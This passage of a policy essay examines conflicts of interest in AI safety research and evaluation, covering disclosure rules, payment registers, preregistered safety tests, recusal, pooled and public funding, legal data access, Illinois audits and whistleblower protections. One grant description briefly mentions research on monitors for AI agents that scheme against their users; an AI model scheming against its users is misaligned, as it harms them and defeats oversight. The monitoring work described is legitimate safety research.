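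A representative of *The Journal of Philosophy* said the journal would consider the letter before reopening to submissions the following month. Some philosophy journals already require disclosure, as Kumar notes in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*.

### AI conferences and work published elsewhere

Most AI research appears at conferences, whose disclosure rules vary. Since 2020, NeurIPS has required authors to declare their funding and competing interests in the final version of a paper. Reviewers don't see the declaration, because it could reveal who wrote an anonymous submission. ICLR, another leading conference, invites authors to include an optional ethics statement that can cover conflicts of interest and sponsorship. The main conferences in language processing had no requirement like NeurIPS's when Bosten and Kleinberg studied them.

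Conferences collect information about employers and recent co-authors to help them avoid sending a paper to the authors' close colleagues for review. They don't give this information to readers, and it doesn't cover shares or consulting fees.

Much AI safety work never goes through a conference or journal. Companies publish safety reports on their own websites, and independent researchers post papers in online archives or essays on forums. A company's report carries the company's name but rarely reveals which authors own shares or how much the shares are worth. A former employee may publish an essay without mentioning any tie to the company. The 2024 article in which five of the 17 authors did not list their company roles also first appeared on its own website, so no journal's rules applied.

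An employer or funder can cover this work by requiring researchers to disclose their interests wherever the work appears. *AI Security Priorities* disclosed Irregular's commercial interest in a research agenda because of RAND's policy, and by 2009 Columbia University required disclosure in both publications and talks. A large funder of AI safety research could likewise require everyone it supports to add a short statement to all their public work, including blog posts and advice to governments. The statement would have to name the funder, and also the funder's sources of wealth if they included shares in AI companies.

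### Undisclosed ties in social media research

Social media research is a test case for strict disclosure rules when journals rarely check compliance. In 2025 Bak-Coleman and colleagues described the norms for disclosing industry funding in technology research as lenient. Their 2026 study measured how well authors followed the rules of prestigious journals. *Nature* required authors to disclose relevant ties from the past three years, *PNAS* from the past four and *Science* from the past five.

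Of the 295 articles, 49% had an author with a tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft that was recent enough to disclose. Only 20% revealed any tie, even counting authors' affiliations and acknowledgements, and 13% had an explicit declaration of competing interests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found ties in 42% of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests.

These figures depend on a broad definition of what authors should disclose. A tie to any of the four companies counted, even if the article didn't concern that company's platform, and the most common tie was earlier research with a company's employees. Some authors may have thought that an old paper with a Microsoft researcher had no bearing on a study of Twitter. The team replies that a study of one platform can affect its competitors, which is true, but a journal's editors might not always agree.

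But misunderstanding about joint papers can't be the whole explanation, because the mix of funding, jobs and collaboration was similar among disclosed and undisclosed ties. Even authors with ten years of industry support disclosed it in only about 58% of their papers, compared with 52% for those with a single year, a difference that could be due to chance. The team found no clear sign that disclosure had improved over time.

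Lin had asked whether the philosophers' proposal should apply to editors and referees too, and this study suggests it should. Academic editors with recent ties to the four companies handled 35% of the articles that had an academic editor. In about a tenth of those cases, the editor had recently written a paper with one of the authors. Of the 82 referees who agreed to be named, about 30% had recent ties. None of the published articles mentioned these ties, though the referees may have told the editors in confidence.

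Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of articles have an industry tie through an author, editor or referee. This figure is much less certain than the 49%, because it assumes that anonymous referees have ties as often as those who agree to be named. A single tie among several authors, an editor and two referees may also have had no influence on the article.

The count of authors' ties is more likely to be too low than too high. When the team compared editors' CVs with public records, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Unrestricted gifts, shares and consulting fees are especially likely to be missing. Companies could fill much of this gap by publishing lists of the people they pay.

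## Safeguards beyond disclosure

US law requires drug companies to publish lists of the doctors they pay. A register like this doesn't rely on the person with the conflict to report it. Other safeguards go further by reducing the person's stake or limiting what a company can do about an unwelcome result.

### A public register of payments

The Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report almost everything they give to doctors and teaching hospitals, from meals to research grants. They must also report any stake that doctors or their close relatives hold in the company, unless its shares are publicly traded. The government has published the data online since 2014.

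Few patients look at the public records of companies' payments to doctors. In a survey that Genevieve Pham-Kanter and colleagues published in 2017, 12% of Americans knew that the information was public, and 5% knew whether their own doctor had received payments. Journalists and researchers have found the records more useful. In 2018 ProPublica and The New York Times reported that José Baselga, the chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, had failed to disclose millions of dollars in payments from health companies in dozens of research articles, and he resigned within days.

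AI companies could publish a similar list of the outside researchers, universities and charities they support, including with computing power or model access. A private company also knows who owns its shares, so it could report which evaluators and government advisers hold them. The main drawbacks would be paperwork and some loss of privacy, and a threshold like the economists' $10,000 would exempt small payments. The list would still miss gifts to charities from a company's staff. Congress or a state could require companies to publish the list, and conferences could ask the same of their sponsors without waiting for a law.

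### Checking what authors declare

Ties can stay hidden despite a disclosure rule if nobody checks. Conlow describes an agricultural economist whose university web page listed consulting for Walmart, Kroger and several other food companies. The economist mentioned none of them in his recent articles for a journal that he edited and that had a disclosure policy. Conlow suggests that the students who check footnotes for law reviews should also check the ties of any economists an article cites.

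Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who have received its awards or fellowships. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 publications in which independent academics acknowledged the company's funding. The numbers are not directly comparable, since some recipients may have published nothing and others several papers, but the gap justifies a closer look. The team proposes auditing past papers, creating a database of conflicts that journals share, and requiring retraction when authors fail to disclose.

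Retracting a paper over an undisclosed conflict of interest seems too severe, because it would also remove sound evidence. A public correction and a temporary ban on the author would punish the omission while keeping the evidence available. Audits need not take much time. A conference that accepts 5,000 papers could check 100 at random, which would take one person about five weeks at two hours per paper. But each paper would then have only a 2% chance of being checked, so the penalty would have to be severe enough to deter authors.

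### Registering safety tests in advance

Registering a study's plan in advance limits how much a conflict of interest can bias its findings, because researchers cannot quietly switch to a more favorable measure once the plan is public. Leading medical journals have required registration for clinical trials since 2005.

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported in 2015 that 17 of 30 large heart-disease trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published later, when researchers had to declare their outcomes in advance. Better routine care may explain part of the fall, since it makes a new drug's benefit harder to detect. A US government institute funded all these trials, so the fall is better evidence about the effect of researchers' freedom to choose outcomes than about the effect of company money.

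Registration also needs someone to compare the plan with the paper. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 had left out registered outcomes or added new ones without saying so.

An AI company could get around registration more easily than a drug company can. A drug trial takes years and involves hundreds of patients, so it is hard to run one secretly before registering it. An AI company can test its own model's safety overnight, see the results and then register the version of the test that came out well. Bak-Coleman and colleagues raise the same worry about registered reports, in which a journal promises to publish a study whatever it finds. A company that has already seen the data can offer the journal only the studies whose results it likes.

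Registering a test plan would work best if an outside body kept the test questions secret, or if the company had to register before it finished training the model. The plan should state the pass mark, the number of attempts and the tools the model may use. Testers should still be free to investigate unexpected results, as long as they label that work as unplanned. A government institute could run the register cheaply.

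Strict rules could also make independent work look worse than it is. Outsiders often have to reanalyse old data because they can't get new data, and some supporters of registration dismiss unregistered work as exploratory. Meanwhile, journals often waive ethics approval for experiments that companies run on their own users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want to end that exemption, partly because approval records would show how many studies companies start and never publish.

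### Giving up the right of review

Readers distrust a paper most when the data's owner could block its findings, and a contract can remove that power. Barrios and colleagues want journals to reject any paper if the data provider had the right to review it for any reason other than protecting confidential data. They found that the *American Economic Review* had published several articles that acknowledged such a right. They would also require researchers to publish their data agreements, except perhaps the payment terms. Researchers could then tell a company that no good journal would accept a paper written under terms that broke these rules.

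A waiver doesn't help much if the company still chooses the data. Barrios and colleagues quote leaked messages from Uber about an academic who had finished a paid study and wanted data for an independent, unpaid one. Executives feared that Uber would "lose editorial control". A senior colleague saw little risk, because "we also decide what data we share with him".

A full waiver is unrealistic for an evaluator that sees security details or training methods. A workable contract would list what the company may remove, set a deadline for objections and let an outside arbiter settle disputes. It would also guarantee the evaluator's right to publish its overall conclusion. Under the International AI Safety Report's simpler arrangement, companies comment on drafts but the independent writers have full discretion over the content. That works for a review of mostly public evidence, where the companies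 have few secrets to protect.

### Recusal and limits on shares

Government AI institutes can draw on existing rules for officials. US federal employees commit a crime if they work on a matter that affects their own financial interests, their spouse's, or those of an organisation they are negotiating a job with, unless an exemption or waiver applies. This rule covers staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models. Unlike charity staff, officials who have to sell shares can usually defer the tax on their gains, which makes the rule less costly to obey.

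The investor Ian Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building large AI models when he took charge of the British government's AI taskforce in 2023. The taskforce later became the AI Security Institute. Selling holdings removes the stake in a company's future profits, but it does not remove any friendships with people there or hopes of a later job.

The longest record of recusal comes from the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on new drugs. Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one member disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of all committee members withdrew. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made most votes less favourable to the drug but would not have changed any meeting's outcome.

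In a later study, Pham-Kanter found that committee members tended to favour a drug's maker if they had ties only to that company. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias. A panel that judges one company's model should therefore worry more about a member with shares in only that company than about one who consults for that company and four of its competitors. This reasoning does not apply to regulation of the whole industry, where all five companies may want the same thing.

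Excluding everyone with ties to AI companies would remove much of the expertise, since few people outside them have trained a very large model. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which decides whether substances cause cancer, has a good compromise. It invites specialists with conflicts to share what they know at its meetings, but they cannot chair the meetings, write about the cancer evidence or take part in the final judgement. The UN's AI panel could treat its members from Google DeepMind and Microsoft the same way when it discusses their employers.

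Conflicts of interest from future jobs are harder to handle. Barrios and colleagues point out that the pressure is worst when an industry has few employers, because a researcher who offends one has few alternatives. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement California's AI safety law, shows how quickly people move. By the time it came out, one of its 13 authors worked at Anthropic, two at Coefficient Giving and one at a California state agency, and one of its five advisers had joined OpenAI. The report discloses all these moves, which is more than most publications do, but it doesn't say when the job talks began.

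A panel or institute could require members to declare negotiations with a prospective employer as soon as they begin, as US officials must, and to step back from work involving that employer. A long ban on joining a company afterwards would be a stronger safeguard, but it would discourage people from taking short, modestly paid public posts unless the government paid them during the ban.

### Funds that pool company money

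A company that funds research directly can choose researchers whose methods or topics suit it. A pooled fund is meant to prevent this by having companies pay into one pot and letting someone else decide who receives grants.

The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is the best example of successful safeguards. Since 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry have each supplied about half of its core budget. One committee of scientists chooses the research and a separate one reviews the results. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis of two studies that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. Industry critics had attacked both studies, but the reanalysis largely confirmed their findings.

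Pooling companies' money is not enough to make research independent of them. American tobacco companies pooled their research money for decades through their own council, which funded a lot of work on causes of disease other than smoking. Unlike that council, the Health Effects Institute has a government agency as an equal partner.

The closest equivalent in AI, the AI Safety Fund, began in October 2023. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, it has more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn. The fund's independence depended on a single outside contractor, the Meridian Institute, which ran it at first. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, which is the companies' own association, has managed the fund since then.

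In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. Most concerned biological threats, cyberattacks or the behaviour of AI agents. The recipients included Apollo Research, which is building monitors for agents that scheme against their users, and Morgan State University, which is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity with and without AI. None of the project titles mentioned discrimination, jobs or the companies' own conduct. The fund issued its calls for proposals in late 2024, when Meridian still ran it, so the change of manager does not explain the choice of topics.

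*The case for independent AI safety funding*, from a rival fund, argues that companies favour research that suits their strengths, such as tests for dangerous abilities, and neglect alignment theory and interpretability work on small models. The fund wants donations, so it has a stake in this argument, though the list of grants broadly supports the claim. Pooling prevents one company from vetoing research on its own product, but it can't help with topics that every donor dislikes.

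A levy would make a pooled fund more independent. If companies had to pay a fixed share of their revenue for ten years, none could threaten to leave after an unwelcome study. Either a government would have to impose the levy, or the companies would have to sign a long contract. The Alignment Project is a partial model, since the British government runs it and companies contribute. According to Granted AI, a website about grants, OpenAI's contribution is $7.5 million.

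### Public funding

Governments could also pay for research, which would let researchers choose topics that no company or donor wants to support, but public grants can be small compared with company budgets. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that the US government spent $267 million on grants for research on misinformation and disinformation during the four years of the Biden administration. Meta spent roughly that much on research and development every two days in 2024, though most of it went to building products rather than studying their effects.

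Public funding exposes researchers to political pressure. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Two months later, the US National Science Foundation began cancelling grants for research on misinformation. A researcher who depends on one government is therefore in much the same position as one who depends on one company, although a government is less likely to have a financial stake in the product.

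Public programmes can also depend on companies for equipment. The US government's pilot scheme to give academics computing power, which began in 2024, relies partly on donations from technology companies, including some that build AI. The best protection is to have several funders with different interests, so that no single funder can end a line of research.

### Legal access to data and models

Without a legal right to data, outside researchers can work only as long as a company allows it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that X told some researchers to delete all the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month.

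The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to obtain data from social media platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. A national regulator decides whether they qualify, so the company can't choose who gets access, though it can ask for changes to a request to protect security or trade secrets.

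Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data under the EU's Digital Services Act only since 29 October 2025, so there is little record of how this works in practice. The act's rules on public data are older, and companies have not always followed them. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. The act applies to a chatbot only if the Commission treats the chatbot as a covered service. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, but these powers give ordinary researchers no rights.

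The main drawback of giving researchers access to company data is the risk to privacy. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest secure rooms like those used for US census data, where researchers can analyse records but not take copies away. They also suggest requiring companies to publish internal research after a delay, or at least to list their experiments. Such a rule could discourage companies from doing the research at all. Casper and colleagues note that lawyers already advise companies against putting dangers in writing, because the documents could be used against them in court. Any requirement to share safety research should therefore include a requirement to conduct it.

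### Outside audits

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of AI companies. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York has such a requirement. From 2028, a company that has annual revenue above $500 million and trains models using more than a set amount of computing power must hire an auditor every year.

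The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an Illinois General Assembly bill, forbids the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other. The auditor's payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the company can insist that people read them on its premises without taking notes. The report must name everyone who worked on the audit and state any conflicts of interest they have.

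The law has several weaknesses. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. A company with modest promises can therefore pass easily. The company also redacts the report before sending it to the state, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds no explicit right for state officials to see the full version. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is very little for companies of this size. Because the law uses computing power to define which models it covers, it could also miss a dangerous model trained efficiently.

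The biggest weakness is that the company chooses and pays its auditor, much as bond issuers choose and pay rating agencies. The ban on payment by results doesn't stop a company from hiring a more agreeable auditor the next year.

Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. The experiment assigned auditors at random for about half of 473 factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, and measuring smoke is much easier than judging an AI system. Even so, the experiment is the most direct evidence that changing who appoints and pays an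 auditor changes what the auditor reports.

A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would have the federal government license and oversee AI auditors, but companies would still hire them, according to DLA Piper. The draft would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. If Congress passed it unchanged, the Illinois audits might never start.

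### Protection for employees who report risks

Employees may know about a test that the company never published or showed to an auditor. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report a crime or a breach of regulations, but many AI risks come from conduct that is legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a June 2024 open letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind raised this problem.

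California's law, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no rule. Illinois and Connecticut have copied much of it, while New York's AI safety law has no such protection. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, large developers in Illinois must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates on each report. Employees in California can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, but in Illinois only the attorney general can enforce the law.

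Whistleblower protections are narrow. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people the California law covers. The Illinois bill covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, might not have qualified. The bill also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so it would not cover someone who found that a model discriminated against job applicants.

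Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

Rewarding whistleblowers may work better than only protecting them. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large American corporate frauds and found that employees exposed 41% of those in health care and 14% of those in other industries. In health care, the law often gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers. A similar reward for AI would need a fine large enough to share, and it could attract false reports. It would also give employees a financial stake in finding danger, so a regulator would have to check their evidence as carefully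 as the company's.

### An evaluator with several conflicts

Suppose a charity tests a company's new AI model. Twelve of its 20 staff used to work for the company, and some of them still own shares. Its main donors own shares too. The company gives the charity access under a confidentiality agreement and can remove non-public details from the report. The charity concludes that the model poses little risk.

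The conclusion may be right, but many of the people behind it had a reason to hope for it, and readers can't see the evidence. Each safeguard would change something different:

| Safeguard | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Register and audits of disclosures | Readers learn which staff own shares | The staff still write the report |
| Advance registration | The charity can't move the pass mark or drop a bad result | Staff still interpret unclear behaviour |
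| No veto for the company | The company can remove only agreed secrets | The company still chooses the evaluator |
| Recusal and sale of shares | Nobody who profits from the result writes it | Friendships, hopes of a job and the donors' shares |
| Pooled or public funding | The charity can afford to upset its donors | Pressure from the industry or the government |
| Legal access | The company can't punish a bad report by ending access | Sympathy for former colleagues |
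| Protection for employees | Someone inside can report a test the charity never saw | Perhaps nobody knows or dares |

The charity might even qualify as an auditor in Illinois. The bill forbids a financial interest between the company and the auditing organisation. It requires the auditor to list its staff's conflicts but doesn't clearly ban those conflicts, and it doesn't mention donors.

The formula for post-study probability helps to show which safeguards matter most. In the earlier example, an honest test cleared 10% of the dangerous systems, and a biased tester also cleared 30% of all the systems that an honest test would have stopped. Suppose that better access halves the share of dangerous systems that an honest test misses, and that greater independence cuts the bias from 30% to 10%:

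| Change | Share of cleared systems that are dangerous |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2% |
| Better access only | 3.8% |
| Less bias only | 2.3% |
| Both | 1.7% |

These figures are invented, but the pattern makes sense. Better access alone does little if testers can find evidence of danger and still convince themselves to dismiss it. Without this bias, the same improvement in access would halve the danger, from 1.2% to 0.6%.

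The most useful combination would be an evaluator that the company doesn't choose, funding that neither the company nor its shareholders can withdraw, a legal right of access, and an outside arbiter for redactions. Together, these would remove the company's main ways of punishing an unwelcome report. Leaving one out could undo much of the benefit, since a company could still punish an evaluator with secure funding by ending its access. Former employees of the company could still explain how its systems work, but people without shares in the company or recent ties to it should write the conclusion.

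Having a public body appoint evaluators would require a law and could take years. In the meantime, the charity could register its tests and make its staff sell their shares without anyone's permission. It could also publish its access agreement, unless the agreement forbids that. With the company's consent, the charity could ask a second team with no former employees to read the unredacted evidence and say publicly whether it agrees.
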